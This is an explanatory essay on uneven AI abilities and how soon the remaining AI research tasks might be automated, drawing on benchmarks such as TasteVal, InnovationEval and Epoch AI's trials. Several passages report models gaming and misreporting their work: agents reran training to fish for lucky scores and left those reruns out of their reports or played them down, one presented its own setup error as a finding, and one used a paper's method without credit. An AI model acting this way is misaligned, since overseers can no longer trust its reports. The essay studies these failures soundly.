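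The essay concludes that software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. On METR's trend, the length of task AI can complete would have to double about 16 times to go from two hours to that size. The author estimated that this would take until the early 2030s if each doubling takes four months, or until 2035 if each takes seven. Becoming reliable enough could take a few more years.

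AI research may not need projects that large. A commenter on the essay who works on language models said that the average research project lasts three or four months and that even major ones rarely exceed nine. The commenter also thought that AI research as industry labs now practice it was unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole, and expected AI to be able to do a medium-sized project by 2028. Three people working for six months is 1.5 person-years, about six doublings short of 100. By the essay's method, that would make the date two years earlier at the faster pace and three and a half years earlier at the slower one. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that how long the last tasks take to automate depends partly on how large research projects need to be.

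Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what makes real projects hard. It excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and its briefs contain everything the agent needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such benchmarks would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions. In Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work, no model met the standard for employees, which is consistent with their argument. AI researchers often have to decide what a project should be before anyone can write a brief, and neither the MIT tasks nor the freelance projects test that.

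## Trials on AI research tasks

AI models' failures at reading clocks and doing freelance work matter for the pace of AI research only if models have similar weaknesses at the tasks researchers do. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one trial, a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, but no model met the standard for employees in Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work.

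### The list of tasks

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. Next, they design experiments, which includes writing code and collecting data for training or evaluation. Then they run the experiments, which for large training runs means spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Finally, they analyze the results, which may suggest new ideas.

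Steve Newman, who wrote the essay about Google Docs, complained in 2025 that nobody had published a full list of the tasks involved in AI research. He thought descriptions of the experiment cycle left out much of what companies do to improve their models, such as building evaluations, data sets and simulated environments for training. Without a list, people who disagree about how uneven automation will be can't tell which tasks they disagree about.

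Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at such a list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, operations, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. The Labor Department's own O\*NET database is much too coarse for this purpose. For example, the first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

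Epoch AI's researchers tried to split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, which makes the list useful for finding possible residual tasks. They also rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement), though they call the ratings quite subjective. The list describes how people do AI research today, and automated research may not need every task on it. For instance, AI systems might never have to write a memo summarizing their findings if they have other ways of communicating.

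### Why people expected research taste to come late

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Many people expected it to be among the last research skills AI would acquire. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict from summaries which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, although Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste.

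According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* (2026), the Anthropic Institute's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* similarly found that Claude could already match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments, and that research taste was the only thing still clearly left to humans. If AI's taste also improved slowly, the research tasks that depend on it could take a long time to automate.

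### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how quickly one part of research taste is improving. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and protecting them against adversarial prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that companies can't train on them, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, a model has to choose the best 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool ten times as large, in nine languages.

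The tested model only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip widely used for AI) and reports back. Differences between models should therefore reflect their choice of experiments and not their coding skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

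The main measure is the compute multiplier:

m = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

The score used is the lower of the model's and the expert's final scores. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40, m is 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 4, m is 0.1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
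|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, and it cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison disadvantages the models because it sets their average over six runs against the best human attempt. The intervals are wide because results vary enormously between tasks and there are only eight tasks (seven for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which each refused one). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

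#### Faster experiments, slower gains in results

Progress has been slower on final scores, which measure the quality of the result after the full 40 hours. Models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months on this measure, with no sign of acceleration.

Diminishing returns can produce this kind of difference. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 on the last 5%. A model that reaches the same 95% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.25 (10/40). A slightly better model that matches the expert's final score after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2 (40/20). Its multiplier is eight times as high, but its final result is only about 5% better. The example is simplified, since Jaffe and Sherburn's full method also compares models with each other, but it shows why efficiency can grow faster than the quality of research.

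The three-month figure is more relevant when a laboratory is short of computing power for experiments, because doubling the multiplier is then like doubling the time available on the same chips. The 14.6-month figure is a better guide to how good the results will be.

#### What happens without a score

TasteVal gives models the problem and a quick, reliable way to score solutions, but researchers often have neither. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four of the tasks that withheld the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. On these versions, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

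At the recent pace of progress, a model would make up a loss of that size in three to four months. This estimate is very rough, because with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant, and the interval for Opus 5.0 would allow a lag of about seven months. The human experts never attempted the messy versions, and they might also have done worse on them. Still, the loss of a clean score seems to have set the models back by months rather than years, at least on problems that someone else had already chosen.

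#### New ideas and doubtful results

Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined existing methods. The human experts didn't invent a new component in these trials either. Of their solutions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, so the result can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

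The humans and Fable 5.1 differed more clearly in how they treated chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the humans with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

Models are also improving more slowly at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. Models have closed about half of the gap between the error from simply repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it around October 2030. A researcher who predicts badly can run the experiment instead, but this is much less practical for a three-month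 training run than for a one-hour experiment, so forecasting could remain a weakness where mistakes are most expensive.

Laboratories may be able to overcome some of this by spending more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and the cost rose by 53%, although the interval for the multiplier's increase includes no gain. The model began writing down predictions in advance and setting conditions for stopping an experiment early.

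### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI staff tested AI models on tasks from their regular work, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. They graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

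Hong published results for newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee would. If these results are comparable with the earlier ones, the shortfall of Anthropic's models halved from one model to the next, while that of OpenAI's models didn't change.

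As with partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that scores 82%. Hong and colleagues add that models may satisfy the easier requirements first. In one task, a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

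Models had similar problems with the research tasks in the November round. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. The last weakness is a particular problem for automation, because a model that can't recognize better work will have difficulty improving its own or supervising another model's.

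The headline result, that nothing passed, is partly due to how the tasks were selected, as low scores on new benchmarks often are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The scores and descriptions of failures are more informative than the headline result.

### Whole research projects

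In other trials, agents had to carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, in which an agent has to find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. In the paper's method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

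Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its own reruns out of its report. Owen and Bye's team therefore had to check every result.

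GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Astra did best, using a partial version of SDPO without crediting the paper.

This is a severe test, and InnovationEval has used only one paper so far. Published methods are the successes that remain after many other projects failed, so a good human researcher with the same resources might well have found nothing as useful. The comparison shows that agents can't yet produce such a result on demand, but not how far they are from an average researcher.

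*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two "shadow evaluations". In each, agents worked for six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, on the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so they could not have memorized it. Its authors then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by the same evaluators, argues that benchmarks provide little evidence about automated research in general, because they are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results.

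### How the results fit together

Part of the explanation is that TasteVal tests a single skill, while real projects require many at once. But having to write the code as well doesn't seem to be the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both design and program the experiments, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the two jobs were separate.

The scoring probably matters more. In TasteVal, a model can try a bad idea, see a low score and drop it, so the mistake wastes only some computing time. GPT-6 Astra had no score to check against when it mistook its own setup error for a discovery, and that one mistake spoiled the whole result. A model could therefore be very efficient at searching for a better score but unreliable at work that depends on noticing its own errors.

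But InnovationEval did have scores to improve, and the agents still did poorly. Existing methods weren't enough there, whereas on TasteVal a good combination of known techniques could beat the experts, whose own solutions were mostly combinations too.

The trials also measure different things. TasteVal compares a model's speed with an expert's, while Epoch AI judges whether the finished work is acceptable. A model can beat an expert in a 40-hour contest with a result that isn't good enough to publish. Managers send human drafts back too, so a model that fails Epoch's standard on the first attempt might still meet it after comments.

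### Tasks that still need people

The most common weakness is in judging whether a result is real. Fable 5.1 rarely checked for chance variation, the agents in InnovationEval exploited it, and GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its experiment for a finding. Developers might fix some of this fairly easily by training models to routinely repeat experiments with different random numbers. Knowing which surprising results to recheck is harder to turn into a routine.

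Choosing what to work on is the other main candidate, and TasteVal doesn't test it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. However, an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues (cited by Chan, Padarath and colleagues) found that AI could sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. Unlike that experiment, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, which is a reasonable test of taste only if the experts are right about which proposals will turn out well. Their disagreements with each other suggest that they often aren't sure.

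Developers' accounts also differ about which tasks remain. According to Anthropic's report, the remaining tasks require taste, but OpenAI's agents still failed three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference that autumn. Some engineering may therefore remain too, so "taste" is too simple a name for what is left.

None of these trials measures how much human time the remaining tasks take, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies track this directly by recording how researchers divide their time. They also suggest tracking the number of researchers, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. If a company's researchers spent most of their hours on one kind of task while output kept growing, that task would be a likely bottleneck. Because the figures may be commercially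 sensitive, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for companies to report some of them confidentially.

They also expect the tasks to change. As AI does more of the research, people may spend more of their time checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly, as Owen and Bye's team had to do for every result. Checking could become one of the largest tasks left to people, although it takes up only a small part of a researcher's week today.

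### Constant pressure to automate AI research

Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that automation of AI research should advance more steadily than automation of other intellectual work. Every leading company wants to automate AI research and cares about other jobs mainly as a way to raise or earn money. The companies therefore work on research tasks all the time and are unlikely to have left easy gains untouched. Teachers and novelists, by contrast, may see little change until developers turn to their work, and then a great deal at once.

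If Paleka is right, AI's weak spots in other fields are poor evidence of how long the last research tasks will take to automate, since developers may have neglected those weak spots. AI research should have fewer neglected tasks. But a task that still needs people after years of effort to automate it is more likely to be hard for AI, so the remaining tasks could be fewer but harder to automate.

The TasteVal trend doesn't look very steady, since progress sped up almost fivefold at the end of 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also think laboratories may not yet be training directly for taste in choosing experiments. If so, the gains so far are a by-product of general improvement, and direct training could add to them. However, developers may want to automate this task without having a good way to train for it. They can generate as many coding problems with checkable answers as they like, but they may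 have to wait months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing.

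## Why abilities are uneven, and whether the causes will last

Slow feedback on research directions is one of several proposed causes of uneven AI abilities. Today's weak spots support a forecast about AI research only if their causes last and also affect AI research.

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists four causes in her October 2025 talk. AI does worse where results are hard to verify, where the relevant context doesn't fit into a prompt, where someone is trying to make it fail, and where the work is physical. Toner still thinks the transition could be fast and disruptive, and compares it to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out in the end, but with a lot of turbulence on the way. Companies may use some abilities 100,000 times as intensively while struggling to get others to work at all.

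### Adversaries and physical work

The last two causes should matter least for AI research. An agent that deals with the public has to withstand people who try to trick it, and a military system faces an enemy with strong reasons to trick it. Toner describes a scientific team, by contrast, as a "fully cooperative setting" where nobody wants the AI to fail. A research agent that browses the web can still come across hostile instructions, but a lab can limit what the agent reads.

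Toner's example of physical work is her husband's chemistry laboratory, where he builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. She doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior scientist can, even over a video call. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly run their experiments on computers. People still have to replace failed chips in data centers, but that is a job for technicians more than researchers.

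Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, expects full automation to arrive at about the same time for all tasks except vision and physical ones. These exceptions matter little for AI research, which involves little physical work and where poor vision is often easy to work around. If he is right about the other tasks, the last AI research tasks would be automated soon after the rest.

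### Context that doesn't fit into a prompt

One of Toner's colleagues manages CSET's finances almost full-time. The job requires using several awkward university portals, working from partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Nobody can paste this kind of knowledge into a prompt the way a programmer can paste a codebase. Toner adds that an AI system built for this job would probably be useless elsewhere.

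AI research falls in between. Code, papers and experiment logs are already text, but the reason a team gave up on an approach may exist only in people's memories. An AI company has unusually strong reasons to fix this, because a system designed around its own research could speed up the development of all its later models, while one designed around Georgetown's accounts would save a few salaries. The company can also tell its staff to write more down. This cause of uneven abilities may therefore last longer in many offices than in AI laboratories.

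### Results that are hard to verify

When developers have a reliable signal of success, they can use reinforcement learning to make a model very good at a task. Toner thinks this is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and coding. Her example of a task without such a signal is planning children's summers around camps, reviews and friends' plans, which doesn't take great intellect but is hard to score.

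In *Andrej Karpathy*, the transcript of a conference interview, OpenAI co-founder Karpathy (2026) says that ordinary programs automate what people can specify in code, while language models automate what people can verify. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that for a model to practice a task, it must be able to start again, make many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each one. Research tasks meet these conditions to very different degrees.

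| Research task | Can start again | Allows many attempts | Has an automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-hour training experiment | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Three-month training run | Yes | No | Partly |
| Choosing a research direction | Hardly | No | No |

One machine running experiments back to back would produce 8,760 results in a year if each took an hour, but only four if each were a three-month training run. A research direction may not produce even one clear result, because rival methods and hardware change while researchers are working on it.

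Even in coding, automatic checks miss part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked, but poor test coverage, formatting or general quality made it hard to use without changes.

#### Do long coding tasks require general skills?

Eli Lifland, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that how easily work can be checked matters less as tasks get longer. A coding project that takes people months may have a clear test at the end but few checkable steps along the way, and its goals are often vague. Training a model on such a project could therefore be about as hard as training it on a short task with no clear test. Lifland also argues that the model would need to be good at pursuing goals over long periods in many situations, and that this skill should transfer to other fields. If so, AI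 wouldn't automate coding long before it automated research that is harder to check.

Later results seem to count against this. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that models could often complete huge software projects with easy-to-check results. He expected their 50% time horizon on such projects to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, provided the work didn't require many new ideas. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the example of converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in a week. The post also describes models of this generation as struggling with original research.

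But these projects may not be the kind Lifland had in mind. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that models succeed partly because such work is easy to divide and delegate, even to a very large team of people who know little about the whole. A model can also write tests for each piece, which provide the missing intermediate checks. Lifland's argument still applies to vague projects that are hard to divide. This would imply that AI automates easily checked coding early, and that it automates the hardest coding later, at about the same time as research. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

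#### Making research easier to check

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that AI research is too messy to judge with simple checks. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes launch a large training run on little more than a feeling. While working on the Tülu 3 models, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the models' mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

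In a reply to the essay, Greenblatt suggests that developers could train a model for such work by rewarding it for research insights that improve performance in small experiments, and by training it to forecast the results of training runs. He also expects some of the skill to come from generalization, as many of AI's current abilities did.

These proposals would turn part of research taste into a verifiable task. They depend on small experiments predicting the results of large ones, which isn't always true in AI. TasteVal gives mixed evidence, since models became much better at choosing experiments but improved more slowly at predicting the results. Karpathy thinks developers can eventually make almost everything verifiable to some extent, for instance by having several models judge a piece of writing, but this would reward the wrong thing if the models can't recognize better work.

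### Skills that models haven't practiced

Verifiability can't explain every weak spot. In the spring of 2026, Karpathy found that leading models advised people who wanted to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 meters away. The same models could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines, but they got this question wrong even though its answer is easy to check.

Karpathy attributes jaggedness to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He recalls that OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this for general progress, but he says OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the training set. If abilities depend this much on what developers include, a model may be weak at a task just because they haven't worked on it yet.

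*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) builds on this to argue against expecting a sudden leap to AI that is superhuman at everything. Models become good at what they can practice, and companies lack the data to let them practice most things. Text about a task usually describes or comments on it without recording the steps. For example, Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion, but writing such advice doesn't teach it to win. Coding is different because the text is the work itself.

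Lifland replies that once AI learns from examples much more efficiently than people do, it can quickly acquire whatever knowledge a new field requires. Reed objects that efficiency can't help where there are no examples. He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because much of the missing information concerns how customers, voters or enemies will react, and nobody knows that until they react. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks an isolated data center would get better at benchmarks without getting much better at the real tasks.

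This argument is stronger for restaurants and drone design than for AI research. An AI company has its own code, experiment logs and failed projects, and it can try new tools on its own staff. Reed makes an exception for coding partly because companies are their own customers there. His main claim is that automating AI research wouldn't quickly automate everything else, which could be true even if the last AI research tasks are automated quickly. But part of his argument does apply to research. Automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to compare two methods that let a model learn on the job, and they may have to get those problems from customers.

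#### One repair at a time

Reed also asks whether developers can keep fixing weak spots individually. He cites a description by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of an engineer spending a week on one failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, 100 engineers could work through 1,000 failures in ten weeks. Building these environments is also mostly programming, which AI already does well.

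Fixing a model's failures would take much longer if each one became visible only after developers had fixed the one before. Fifty rounds of repair and retraining at a month each would take more than four years, however many engineers were available. Computer use has partly followed this pattern. After models learned to click accurately, longer tasks exposed new problems.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees the demand for training environments as a sign that companies don't expect a general solution soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that teaching models to use a browser or a spreadsheet in advance would be pointless if they could soon learn these skills on the job. But a company might want a product that can use spreadsheets this year even if it expects a better method in three years, so the demand is weak evidence about how long the problem will last.

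### Two experiments with small models

Large models have learned from so much data that it is hard to find out why they fail. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 used models small enough for researchers to control everything the models learned.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on solutions to a million randomly chosen boards of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorized the answers, because there are over ten trillion possible boards.

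But the model failed on a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. On a board that was already solved, it kept playing until it made an illegal move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so a user looking for low confidence would have missed them.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Every training solution passed through a position one move from the end, but only after a long list of earlier moves. The model was therefore trained on the last move a million times, but didn't learn to make it when the puzzle started one move from the solution.

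This kind of weakness should be easy to fix once someone notices it, by adding easy boards to the training data. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes a similar point about the large models of early 2025, which failed at a sliding puzzle. The author was certain that they could learn it with training, but worried that so much other training hadn't already taught them something so simple.

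*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) found weaknesses that were harder to fix. Its networks saw boards of numbers and predicted the category of the next board, which required the total in one of five slots and a memory of earlier boards. Their predictions were almost perfect on average, but their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points on some specially constructed sequences. They also misread some boards, mostly those with totals close to the cutoffs between categories.

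Extra training on boards at the cutoffs didn't fix the problem consistently. In another test, Tsiokos started with a component that calculated the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases, then trained it only to improve the final prediction. After a single training step, the component was right in 393, 5 and 518 cases in three runs. When Tsiokos blocked that training signal from reaching the component, it still got every case right. Training one skill can therefore damage another, so missing examples are not the only cause of jaggedness.

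It is unclear how much of this applies to leading models. Tsiokos's networks have about 40,000 parameters, so a model with 100 billion parameters is 2.5 million times as large. The larger model has much more room for separate skills and has learned from a far wider range of text. It can also write a program to solve the 15 puzzle, which Bhatia's model can't do because it has learned only puzzle moves. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce very uneven abilities, but not how long a weak spot would last in a model that a large company is trying to improve. Tsiokos calls the application to larger systems "a test to run".

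#### A theoretical estimate of the lag

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, offers one way to think about how long weak spots last as models grow. It compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with errors more likely on the longer spans. If some spans are two meters long and others eight, doubling the number of pylons shortens them to one and four meters, so the bridge is safer but just as uneven.

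If a task requires spans no longer than some fixed length, the eight-meter spans shrink to that length two doublings after the two-meter ones. With one doubling a year, the lag would be two years, even though the relative unevenness never changes. This assumes that new knowledge is spread evenly. Developers can shorten the lag by concentrating on the long spans, but a span may not shrink at all if they have no way to get data for it.

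### Greenblatt's case for automation everywhere at once

Part of the disagreement about the last tasks comes from how forecasters define their milestones. As Greenblatt points out, each milestone in *AI 2027* refers to the weakest ability that could delay the work. A "superhuman AI researcher" therefore has to outperform people even at the research task AI is worst at. No research tasks are left to automate after that milestone, so if the last ones are automated slowly, that must happen before it.

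Other milestones can be reached while people still do some of the work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date is weak evidence about when the last engineering task will be automated, because a company could prefer AI to its engineers while AI still did some things badly.

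In his reply to Lambert, Greenblatt roughly estimates the gap between automating research engineering and automating all AI research. He thinks people without AI help would take about 3 to 10 years to close it with a fixed amount of computing power. He also expects fully automated engineering to make research about three times as fast. At that speed, closing the gap would take about 1 to 3.3 years, or less if AI speeds up research further along the way.

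The estimate rests mostly on judgment. Greenblatt notes that the field went from AlexNet, an image recognition system, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and the remaining gap seems much smaller to him. But he acknowledges that this progress relied heavily on growing computing power. If closing the gap required 30 years of human work, it would still take ten years with a threefold speedup.

Lifland thinks research taste is the key skill and applies fairly broadly, although expertise in a particular area helps. If most of the remaining research tasks depend on one general skill, improving it would help with all of them, so they may be automated at about the same time. If they depend on many separate kinds of experience, AI may learn them at very different times. By April 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%.

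### Reverse salients

Mollick suggests in One Useful Thing that a weak spot might also not last because it attracts effort, since solving it makes the rest of the system more useful. He calls such a weak spot a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem.

Mollick's main example is image generation. By late 2025, AI had been able to summarize sources and plan a presentation for over a year, but it had to write code to produce the slides, and they were often dull. Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw whole slides with readable text, so presentations suddenly improved without the model needing to understand the subject better. Mollick expects more such jumps, with little warning.

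Concentrated effort improves an ability most when developers can identify the problem, measure progress and generate more training material. Mathematics met all three conditions, and so did much of the computer use that OSWorld tests.

Effort can fail if a necessary ingredient is missing. Object recognition, for example, had to wait for deep learning on graphics processors. Long-term memory may be similar, since it had barely improved by the end of 2025 even though many companies were working on it. Self-driving has also improved slowly despite its obvious commercial value. People remember the weaknesses that were overcome, so a list of past successes exaggerates how reliably effort works.

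Some work also involves waiting that extra effort does little to shorten. Mollick points out that AI can find promising drugs much faster, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and monitor them over time. The closest equivalent in AI research is a long training run whose result nobody can predict from a smaller one.

Companies may also work around a weak spot instead of fixing it. Coey expects them to redesign jobs as sequences of tasks that AI can do reliably. An AI laboratory could do this by favoring projects with quick, measurable results. That would keep automated research moving, but it could also steer it away from ideas that work only at large scale. Lambert doubts that optimizing narrow scores would have led anyone to train GPT-3. AI companies know that AI is weak at choosing such projects, but they can train it to improve quickly only if cheap experiments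 reveal which expensive ones are worth running.

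## How much a few lagging tasks slow research

How much a weak spot in AI's abilities slows research depends on how long it lasts, how much of the work still needs people, and how fast research could go without them.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) roughly estimates how fast fully automated research would go. In its example, a company replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much labor but no more computing power for experiments. Forethought's median guess is that progress in AI software, meaning everything except chips, would be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32.

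Suppose s, the speedup on automated tasks, is 8 in Amdahl's law. If people still have to do tasks that took 0.5% of the original working time, research runs at 7.7 times its old pace instead of 8. Over ten years, that loses 2.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace. If people still have to do 30%, research runs at 2.6 times its old pace and loses 5.4 years' worth of progress in a single year, twice as much as in the ten-year case.

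### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* assumes that AI speeds up research 5-fold at the "superhuman coder" milestone, 25-fold at the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, and later 250-fold and then 2,000-fold. In 2025, Steve Newman argued that Amdahl's law made such figures doubtful. In his example, AI research consists of 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

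Greenblatt replied that the milestones, which refer to AI's weakest relevant ability, already cover those ten activities. He added that AI workers only need to do these activities as well as people, because they would still be much faster. If they work 30 times as fast, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. Research would reach that limit only if everything else took no time. If the other 99% of the work became 900 times as fast, the overall speedup would be about 700.

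Newman answered that speed doesn't help if the output is too poor to use. If AI chooses experiments badly, even a huge number of fast copies might not help much, and people would still have to make the choices. Greenblatt said this might be true of earlier systems but not of a superhuman AI researcher. He suggested that Newman really disagreed about how long it would take to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. *AI 2027* puts this at 1.5 to 10 years if people do the research without AI help, and Newman agreed that he thought this was too short.

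In a follow-up, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone. He said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach, which wouldn't necessarily change how quickly research speeds up.

Newman still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. He also wondered whether AI could get so much more out of a fixed supply of chips, data and human experts, since even minor problems would prevent a 2,000-fold speedup. At that speed, a year of work that used to take about 2,000 hours takes one hour. If one task in that work still took people an hour, the speedup would fall to about 1,000-fold.

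Greenblatt also considered computing power the more important limit. He guessed that the median employee of an AI company uses it about a tenth as well as the best one. He extrapolated that AI with much better research taste could make the same experiments more than 100 times as useful. This is far more optimistic than Forethought's median guess, but both figures rest largely on judgment. Despite his optimism, Greenblatt thought the speedups in *AI 2027* were too high.

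### Weak links

In economists' weak-link models, unlike in Amdahl's law, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use such a model to study automation across the US economy. Total output is

Y = Z × (∫ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

and the output of each task is

Yᵢ = kᵢKᵢ + lᵢLᵢ

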